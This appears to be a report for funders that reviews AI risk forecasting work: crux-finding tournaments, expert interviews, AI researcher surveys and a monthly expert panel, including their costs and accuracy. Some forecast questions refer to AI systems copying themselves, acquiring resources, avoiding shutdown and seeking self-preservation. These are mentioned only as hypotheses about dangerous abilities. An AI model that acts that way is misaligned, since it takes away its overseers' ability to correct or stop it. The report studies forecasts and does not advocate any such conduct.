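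Let u be a person's current probability of catastrophe and c their probability that the crux event happens. Let u₁ be their probability of catastrophe if it happens and u₀ their probability if it doesn't. Then

VOI = c · K(u₁, u) + (1 − c) · K(u₀, u),

where K(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the improvement in logarithmic score that a person should expect from replacing the old probability q with the new probability p, if p is right. The organisers asked participants for u, c and u₁, then calculated u₀ from the rule that today's forecast must equal the weighted average of the two possible later ones: u = c · u₁ + (1 − c) · u₀.

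When that rule holds, VOI is also the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(u) = −u log u − (1 − u) log(1 − u).

Entropy is zero for someone who is certain. The answer to the best conceivable question would reveal whether the catastrophe happens and so remove all of a person's entropy. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore report VOI as a percentage of this maximum.

In their example, a concerned participant starts at 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the entropy is 0.244 at 25%, 0.101 at 6.2% and 0.264 at 29.7%. The expected entropy after the crux resolves is

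0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.264 ≈ 0.231.

The fall is about 0.013, or 5.2% of the original 0.244 (own calculation). The published figure is 5.29%, which differs because the inputs are rounded.

A question with a one-in-five chance of cutting someone's estimate by three-quarters is worth only about a twentieth as much as knowing the answer. This example represents the best question in the set for the median concerned participant. The median sceptic's best question was worth 9.53% as much as knowing the answer, but sceptics had much less uncertainty to resolve. As the table shows, no single question resolving by 2030 did as well for a whole group.

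| Event by 2030 | Median chance, sceptics | Median chance, concerned | Median VOI, sceptics (% of maximum) | Median VOI, concerned (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0% | 2.43% |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are formally at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0% | 2.04% |
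| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.29% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. Participants probably meant that if people whose judgment they trust became more or less worried, they would assume something important had happened, not that they would copy their peers. That is reasonable, but it gives a funder little to monitor because it doesn't specify what would have happened.

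Six questions, some on popular topics, had no value as cruxes for the median member of either group. They included the one on economic growth and one on whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release. Poor wording may explain some of these results. Both groups cared about whether AI systems tend to seek resources and self-preservation whatever their goals (instrumental convergence), but neither got any value from a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate this tendency.

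The mathematics question did only slightly better. Its list included the Millennium Prize problems and those of David Hilbert's 1900 problems that were still unsolved in 2023. The sceptics' probability that AI would solve one of them was twice the concerned group's, but neither group thought they would learn much about the risk of catastrophe from the answer. The concerned group's median estimate of that risk was 20% if AI solved such a problem and 23.75% if it didn't. The sceptics' median was 0.12% if AI solved one and 0.10% if it didn't.

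### The best shared crux

A question can inform both sides without bringing them together. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people. If their probabilities of catastrophe are a and b, their disagreement is

D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a).

The two terms are what each person would gain in logarithmic score by adopting the other's view, if the other is right. VOD is today's disagreement minus the expected disagreement after the crux resolves:

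VOD = D(now) − [w · D(if it happens) + (1 − w) · D(if it doesn't)].

Here w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux, which the organisers calculated as the geometric mean of their odds. A positive VOD means the two people should end up closer together, and a negative one means they should end up further apart.

With 11 people on each side, there are 121 possible pairs. For 49 of them, the question with the highest VOD was a version of the table's question about evaluators. That question is whether METR (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting.

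Rosenberg and colleagues work through the example of the median pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael puts it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30.3 points. If they don't, Blake's would stay at about 0.2% and Yael's would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points. Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%, so w, their combined probability, is 22.17%.

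On these figures, D is expected to fall by 5.35%. Taking 5.35% off the 22.7-point gap gives the published figure of 21.48, though strictly that percentage applies to the logarithmic measure, not to a gap in percentage points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 21.67, so the best shared crux should narrow the disagreement by about one point (own calculation).

Even that point depends on whose probabilities are right. If the chance of the finding is 31.5%, as Yael thinks, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. The gap should hardly change in this case, because Blake's forecast barely moves and, as the sceptic on the call realised, anyone who expects their own forecast to fall on average should lower it now. If the chance is 15%, as Blake thinks, the expected gap is 20.9 points. The predicted convergence therefore comes entirely from Blake's greater confidence that the evidence won't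 appear, in which case the concerned side would gradually become less worried.

The median sceptic would respond more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found these abilities. But to be consistent, someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to evidence that would take them to 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance to evidence that would take them to 20%. Recruiting people with such low estimates therefore made some of the failure to find strong cruxes inevitable.

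Other questions would push the groups apart. The worst was whether the named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Most sceptics would ignore the answer, while the concerned participants would become somewhat more worried if it was no, as was likely. Another was whether economic growth would exceed 15% in a single year by 2070. Participants disagreed about what such growth would mean, so the question wasn't an ideal crux, even though the concerned group gave it a median chance of 43% and the sceptics 2%, with no overlap between the groups' ranges. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that such AI existed.

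All of these measurements rely on people knowing how they would react to hypothetical news, and there is evidence that they don't. In quick forecasts, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 37% if AI caused one disaster and then a larger one by 2030. When participants spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, which meant that the event now lowered their estimate of catastrophe instead of raising it. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would change their views only a little, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because politicians had started paying attention.

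The small sample also adds noise. When Rosenberg and colleagues redrew groups of 11 at random from their participants, the concerned group's top few questions almost always stayed near the top, but the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely due to chance. A funder can rely on the general finding that no single question about 2030 would settle much, but shouldn't choose one question over another because it scored slightly higher.

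### More agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the long run. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI might cause over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in the typical person's well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The sceptics' median probability that at least one of these would happen was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%.

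| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because the medians in different rows can come from different people. Adding up the three periods instead of using the last row gives the groups almost identical totals, 39.6% and 39% (own calculation).

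Timing matters a great deal to a funder. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045. The sceptics expected this in 2450, and three of the 11 answered "never". They doubted that skill at mental work would quickly turn into physical power, and thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people. They also put the chance that people develop powerful AI but don't deploy it widely at 20%, against the concerned group's 4%. Someone who holds these views can believe that AI is very dangerous and still prefer to fund slow, general work on institutions over urgent technical research.

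The two groups also agree less than the totals suggest. For extinction that an AI system intentionally causes by 2100, the sceptics' median was about 0.02% and the other group's was 12%. For a collapse in well-being because people misuse AI, for example to run a surveillance state, the sceptics' median was higher, at 4% against 2%. Adding different outcomes together hides these differences. Nobody has a track record of forecasting over a thousand years, so the totals are better evidence of participants' attitudes than of the danger.

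Rosenberg and colleagues thought a difference in how the groups reason lay behind their disagreement about timing. One concerned participant described it as a choice of default. Sceptics list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, multiply their probabilities and get a small probability of extinction. Concerned participants list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive and get a small probability of survival. Sceptics point to how slowly the world usually changes, while concerned participants point to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

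This account fits what participants wrote, but it is the least tested of the four explanations. The organisers did not measure worldview and say they don't know where the differences come from, though they suggest professional training, personality and social incentives as possible causes. Someone would have to run the same exercise on a different subject to find out whether people who distrust long theoretical arguments about AI also distrust such arguments on other subjects.

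### Interviewing experts for better questions

The institute also looked for cruxes by interviewing people one at a time. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes 24 interviews of about an hour each, 21 with experts on AI or existential risk and three with superforecasters. Open Philanthropy funded this project too.

A conditional tree is a diagram in which each branch shows how an event would change the probability of a final outcome. In a made-up medical example, learning that someone has been vaccinated halves their chance of infection, and learning that they were later exposed to the disease multiplies it by 3.5. In the interviews, the final outcome was human extinction from AI by 2100. After estimating its probability, the expert named an event that was at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. This was often an event that could happen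 by 2030. The interviewer then asked the expert to imagine that the event had happened and to name a later one, and so on for about three dates. Each interviewee could win $1,000 if their interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

A team of eight question writers turned the experts' ideas into questions that an outsider could resolve. One expert, for instance, worried that AI would lock large numbers of people out of some important part of public administration and that the response would be weak. The resulting question resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country cut off at least 1% of the population from their money for a year, keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, or cause one of several similar harms.

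The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters forecast a selection of them and said how each answer would change their estimate of extinction risk. For comparison, they also rated popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews had on average nine times the value of information of the platform questions (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

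### How much the ninefold advantage proves

The platform questions set a low standard. People mostly write and answer them because they find them interesting in themselves, and the ten in the comparison included one about AI playing chess and one about AI making films. The interview questions' ninefold advantage is also small in absolute terms. The interview questions for 2030 averaged about 1.2% of the maximum VOI and the platform questions about 0.12% (own calculation from rounded figures, which put the ratio nearer ten). Answering a typical interview question would still leave almost 99% of a superforecaster's uncertainty in place.

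The researchers' selection method increased the interview questions' advantage. Superforecasters first spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and the researchers used these quick judgments and ratings from colleagues standing in for concerned experts to choose which questions to study in depth. They chose the platform questions mainly by how many people had answered them. The study therefore compares the most promising interview questions with the most popular platform questions.

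As a check, the researchers included two interview questions drawn at random from the bottom half of the first round. These scored 0.26% and 0.02%, while the platform questions ranged from 0% to 0.28%. Two questions are weak evidence, but they suggest that an ordinary interview question may be no better than a popular platform one and that most of the gain comes from filtering. The filter was unreliable, however. It rejected a question about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. The researchers later added this question, and it got the highest score, 6.34%.

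With so few raters, one person can change an average. The question about exclusion from money and voting scored 3.55%, the best result for 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues say that one strongly positive opinion raised its score. Without that question, the ratio for 2030 falls from about ten to about seven (own calculation), so the advantage doesn't depend on it alone. But every rating in the comparison came from the same eight people, or seven for most of the platform questions.

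Those people were also all sceptics, who put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and they had all taken part in the adversarial collaboration. Eleven concerned experts also rated random subsets of the questions. Their top question, whether the world would still lack an aligned artificial general intelligence in 2070, scored 14.7% with them and 0.37% with the superforecasters. They ranked a Metaculus question about machines matching human intelligence third out of 13, while the superforecasters ranked it twelfth. A panel of concerned raters might have found a much smaller advantage for the interview questions, or none.

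The researchers say the method's main limitation is the amount of labour it requires. Participants did a modest share of the work, with about 24 hours of interviews and roughly another 80 to 90 hours of rating, at one or 20 minutes per question (own calculation). Most of the effort went into conducting interviews and drafting, reviewing and rewriting 75 questions, 62 of which received only one-minute ratings. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future. Experts were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to rate questions, so a funder who wants ratings from both sides should budget for persuading specialists to provide them.

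### What a funder could do with the results

Neither project produced a probability that both sides accept. Funders instead got an account of where the two sides disagree, parts of which could affect spending. For example, a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most careful thinkers accepted would lower the concerned group's median from about 25% to 2%, but leave the sceptics' at 0.1%. A foundation whose board includes both concerned people and sceptics may have good reasons to fund alignment theory, but it shouldn't expect success there to end the board's disagreement. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI systems are more promising for that purpose, since nearly everyone in the adversarial collaboration said they would become more worried if the tests found such abilities.

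In both projects, sceptics responded most to concrete harm or to signs that AI was seeking power, while concerned participants cared more about progress on alignment. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments that mainly track AI capabilities and investment may be overrating those signals. Their results only partly support this, because the superforecasters' second most informative question for 2030 was whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would keep doubling every two years.

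We also learn little from single questions about what would happen if several surprises occurred together, as they probably would in a dangerous decade. The adversarial collaboration didn't cover combinations. The conditional trees project made a start by asking superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four of the best questions, but each added question doubles the number of combinations.

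For some decisions the remaining gap may not matter. Several sceptics objected to being called sceptics, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. A funder could have learned this in far less than eight weeks by asking both groups what they would do about the risk.

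## Surveys of AI researchers and a monthly expert panel

A funder who mainly wants to know what AI researchers think can survey them. The best-known series of these surveys comes from AI Impacts, a small research organisation that began surveying authors of machine learning papers in 2016. Its October 2023 survey, described in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), repeated almost all the questions from the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so readers can see how researchers' answers change.

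### Fifty dollars a respondent

AI Impacts offered $50 each to researchers who had published in leading AI venues to take its survey, and about 15% responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people. Paying them all would have cost about $139,000 (own calculation). That is roughly a quarter of the 2022 tournament's budget, for 25 times as many people as finished the tournament, but it excludes staff time.

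The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was about 16%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

With 2,778 answers, random sampling error is tiny, but the 85% who didn't reply are a bigger problem. A median of 5% means that at least half of those who answered gave 5% or more. Depending on what the others would have answered, the share of all invited researchers at 5% or above could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5% (own calculation), though neither extreme is likely. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But that comparison could cover only characteristics known for everyone invited, and nobody knows what those who didn't reply think about extinction.

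### What a change of wording did

AI Impacts gave different versions of the extinction question to randomly chosen respondents. When it asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Naming a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year time limit instead left the median at 5%.

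Answers about the pace of progress varied even more with the wording of the question. Respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation would be fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116. That is 69 years later, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Respondents also predicted later dates when asked for the probability by a fixed year than when asked for the year at a fixed probability.

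These effects limit the value of cheap answers. Quadrupling the number of respondents halves the random error, but it doesn't correct for wording that doubles everyone's answer. A funder who had paid only for the loss-of-control version would have received a precise estimate of 10% without learning that a broader question would produce 5%. AI Impacts deserves credit for splitting the sample between several wordings, which costs almost nothing extra, and for publishing the results. But a funder still has to decide which version to believe, and the survey collected too little reasoning to help.

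One-off surveys also go out of date. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the date from the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents. The two samples differed, so it is hard to tell how much individual researchers changed their minds.

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

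Surveys work better when the funder wants opinions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Someone campaigning for such a policy can use that result even if the researchers are poor forecasters, although the views of those who didn't respond still matter.

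### Paying the same experts every month

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and published its first results that November. The institute asks the same people new questions roughly once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel as a response to weaknesses in earlier surveys, including vague questions and payments that didn't depend on accuracy.

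The panel started with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Staff found the experts through citation counts, conference papers, lists of contributors to leading AI models and the staff pages of think tanks. They also accepted recommendations from people they had invited.

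Recruiting busy specialists for a year of monthly surveys is harder than getting them to fill in one questionnaire. The institute's lists eventually named 4,013 people, of whom 280, or about 7% (own calculation), completed at least one survey. The other experts were recruited elsewhere, presumably mostly through recommendations. Respondents were more likely than people on the original list to have ties to effective altruism (about 28%, compared with 14%) and less likely to work at a top AI lab (8%, compared with 18%).

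Murphy and colleagues used these figures to correct for the imbalance, giving less weight to overrepresented groups and more to underrepresented ones. The main results hardly changed. This is better evidence than AI Impacts could offer, but it has the same limit. If people who worry about AI are more willing than others in their group to take part, and this is true in every group, reweighting won't remove the bias.

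Experts receive $2,000 for a full year (about $167 per survey), superforecasters receive half that, and members of the public receive $8 per survey. Participants can also win prizes for accuracy and good rationales. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. At those medians, an hour of an expert's time costs about $227 and an hour of a superforecaster's about $56 (own calculation).

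The institute hasn't published a budget for LEAP. Murphy and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and Craig Falls as funders, but only the institute's overall grants are public. Participation figures allow a partial estimate of the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. At the standard rates, their fees come to about $59,000, or roughly $10,000 per question for about six questions. Fees for twelve such waves a year would come to about $710,000, or about $2.1 million over three years (own calculations). Prizes, recruitment and the staff who write, analyse and resolve the questions would be extra.

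### What each wave produces

Each wave has five or six questions, on subjects including investment, electricity use, AI's abilities and its effects on society. Some ask for the probability of an event. Others ask for a range, such as the values that a test score has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. A few ask for a single number, such as a prediction of what the panel will think in a later year. Participants see past data and the rules for resolving each question before they answer.

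The ranges show how much of the spread in the forecasts comes from disagreement. Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of working hours and another expects 30%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average variance within the forecasts is 10² = 100. The central forecasts each lie 10 points from their average of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100. Disagreement therefore accounts for half of the total variance of 200.

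Across the first three waves, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total uncertainty and individual experts' own uncertainty for 49%, so about half would remain even if all the experts came to agree. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups, so a funder interested only in the median could probably save money by recruiting whichever kind is cheapest.

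Participants also write a rationale for each forecast. The first three waves produced 1.7 million words of rationales, about 1.1 million of them from the public. Expert rationales averaged 92 words, and superforecasters were almost twice as likely as experts to write more than 100. People and AI models judge the rationales to award the prizes, using criteria that the institute keeps secret so that participants can't tailor their rationales to them.

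Staff then summarise the main arguments for high and low forecasts on each question. For example, panellists forecast when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Those who expected it early pointed to powers in the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected it late thought companies would hold back dangerous models themselves, leaving governments less reason to act. The summaries give funders a usable list of considerations, but the panellists don't argue with each other, so nobody has to answer the other side's best point. One reader of the first results asked for more about the cruxes and less emphasis on the numbers.

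### A vote share reported as a probability

One of the first results to attract attention came from a question about "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms every freelance software engineer and compresses years of research into months or days. The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that this scenario best matched what had happened. The average answer was 23%, which was misread as the probability the average expert gave to rapid progress.

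The two numbers can be far apart. Let p be an expert's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share that would choose it anyway if it didn't. The institute scored answers by squared error, under which the best answer is the expected share:

s = p · a + (1 − p) · b, so p = (s − b)/(a − b).

If s is 23%, an expert who expects the panel to be unanimous and right has a p of 23%. If the expert expects 10% of panellists to be wrong whether or not rapid progress happens, a is 90%, b is 10% and p is about 16%. If the expert expects 20% to be wrong either way, p is 5%. But p can also be higher than s. If the expert expects 30% of panellists to deny rapid progress that has happened, and none to report rapid progress that hasn't, p is 33% (own calculations).

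Two readers spotted the problem in November 2025 and raised it with the institute, which corrected the paper and its summary to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The researchers defended the original question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario happened, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. That is a good reason to include such a question, but they could also have asked for a plain probability, as the critics suggested, with little extra effort.

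Correcting the text couldn't fix the answers already collected. The scenarios took up more than three pages of the survey, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. Others probably misread it too, so the 23% may mix answers to two different questions. One of the critics also objected to the "slow" scenario, in which AI can already do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Anyone who expected less progress had no suitable option.

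The researchers told the critics that their main findings didn't depend on this question, which is fair. But it was one of the few questions about AI progress as a whole, and readers were likely to repeat the result on its own. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, objected to another summary in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), saying that the institute's post on when AI would outperform superforecasters left out nuance that was in the full report. These cases are a reason for funders to read the question behind a forecast before quoting it.

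### What changed between summer 2025 and June 2026

A panel's main advantage over a one-off survey is that it can ask the same people the same question again and compare their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first such comparison, from a wave that ran in April and May. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a 10-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

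| Group | Mean, summer 2025 | Mean, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The expert and superforecaster rows cover the 264 people in those groups who answered both times. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed roughly half the gap between the two groups. But about 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out, and some may have come from people answering a difficult question slightly differently the second time.

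The same wave included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of ability in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Unlike the answer to the earlier question, this is the probability of an event, though the event is the panel's agreement rather than the arrival of AGI.

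If AGI arrives this century, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't, the date by which the experts see an even chance of AGI moves to about 2057 (own calculation, interpolating between their median forecasts). Quoting "AGI by 2050" from this survey therefore overstates the experts' confidence.

### The panel on catastrophe

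A later wave, in May and June 2026, covered the kind of harm that most concerns AI safety funders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
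| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, without either assumption about progress, the experts put the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had put it at 0.35% by 2030. The 2030 estimate seems almost unchanged after four years of much faster progress than most people expected, though the time left until 2030 had halved and the two groups of experts were different.

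For most funders, the panel's smaller and nearer-term questions are easier to use. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster said 70%. They most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as causes. Experts expected annual cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress, or $70 billion with rapid progress. The FBI publishes this figure every year, so the institute can check the forecasts regularly.

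Even careful resolution rules can exclude the event a funder cares about. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two new Anthropic models. The question stayed open because Anthropic had already released the models, although a funder who wanted to know whether governments would intervene now had an answer.

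### Who has been most accurate so far?

Murphy and colleagues planned to use LEAP's results to identify the most accurate forecasters and then see what they think about other questions. The institute restated that plan after the fourth wave, but it doesn't seem to have published a list of top forecasters or accuracy scores for each group. Several of the forecasts can already be compared with actual outcomes, though.

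| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert: AI scores 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Median LEAP expert: 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Median LEAP expert: by the end of 2026, AI completes software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026, during the survey |
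| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming result looks worse than it was, and the question is a poor one for ranking forecasters, because a few problems accounted for the four-year error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that the median expert had not expected AI to reach 33% until 2030. But a reader pointed out that this part of the test then had 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. The previous best models had already solved three between them.

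In October 2026, Todd, a LEAP panellist, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. He found leaders of AI companies slightly too optimistic, and suggests that a good rule would have been to expect anything they promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

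His own forecasts were also mostly too low, although he expected faster progress than most of the panel did. He had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. Given OpenAI's solution in September, the second forecast has a Brier score of about 0.86. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, which would score a respectable 0.16 (own calculations). The later deadline makes the experts look more accurate, since the solution appeared 14 years before it. A funder who cares about timing needs forecasts for several dates, which LEAP collects for many of its questions.

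Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly steady exponential improvement shows up in test scores. If scores double at regular intervals, a system that goes from 2% to 4% in one period should go from 10% to 20% in another, but many people would expect 12%. Giving panellists a plot of the recent trend on a suitable scale would easily correct both mistakes.

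His ranking of the groups is informative but far from a controlled comparison. He chose which forecasts to discuss, and many of them were about measures that rose together, such as test scores and revenue. Company leaders usually made loose public statements without probabilities, and their score depends heavily on which statements one picks. Murphy and colleagues note that several had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, which nobody can fully judge yet. In another prediction, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

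The cautious forecasters have been right about the wider economy so far. Todd and most of them expected that AI wouldn't have had large effects on growth or employment by now, and it hasn't. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Someone who responded to the missed benchmark forecasts by making all their AI forecasts more aggressive would have made some of them worse.

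*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters matched the domain experts on the 2022 tournament's resolved questions, which covered many subjects, so the ranking doesn't show that superforecasters are bad at forecasting in general. They have also been catching up on AI. By spring 2026, their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' and nine years earlier than the public's. If Todd repeats the exercise in 2028, the ranking could be different.

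### What conditional questions add

Forecasts of AI's effects combine a guess about how capable AI will become with a guess about what capable AI will do. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated these two guesses in forecasts of the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public for ordinary forecasts, then for forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They also asked how likely each scenario was.

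The survey took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour and superforecasters $60, with prizes for the best rationales. If everyone in those groups took the average time, payments to participants came to about $160,000, close to what AI Impacts spent on its 2,778 respondents (own calculation). The researchers got usable answers from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and about 400 members of the public. Only about 2.5% of the 4,866 experts they contacted ended up in the final sample. The economists who took part were more junior and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the results to correct for this.

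The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, but the median economist expected little change in economic growth. Without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, the median forecast was 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, close to today's rate. Even assuming rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s. In their rationales, economists most often pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity.

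Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree more about the effects of advanced AI than about how soon it will arrive. A rough calculation shows why. The average economist gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. If growth in the late 2040s is 3.5% in that scenario and 2.5% overall, growth in the other two scenarios must average about 2.3%. The economists at the 25th and 75th percentiles put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7% and 20%. Moving from the lower figure to the higher raises expected growth by only about 0.15 percentage points (own calculation). By contrast, in the economists' combined forecast for the rapid scenario, there is a one-in-ten chance that growth exceeds 8.4%.

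Similarly, after the 2022 tournament, assuming that artificial general intelligence would arrive did little to narrow the gap between forecasts of extinction risk. An economist who expects 3.5% growth from superhuman AI and one who expects 10% need to discuss factories, regulation and how quickly firms adopt new technology.

Conditional questions can also provide an estimate of how much of a change is due to AI. The median economist expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 59.2% if it is slow, compared with 62% in early 2026. The 4.2-point gap between the scenarios is about 60% of the fall expected with rapid progress, or some 11 million people, which the researchers round to "roughly half" and 10 million. They caution that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate AI's effect.

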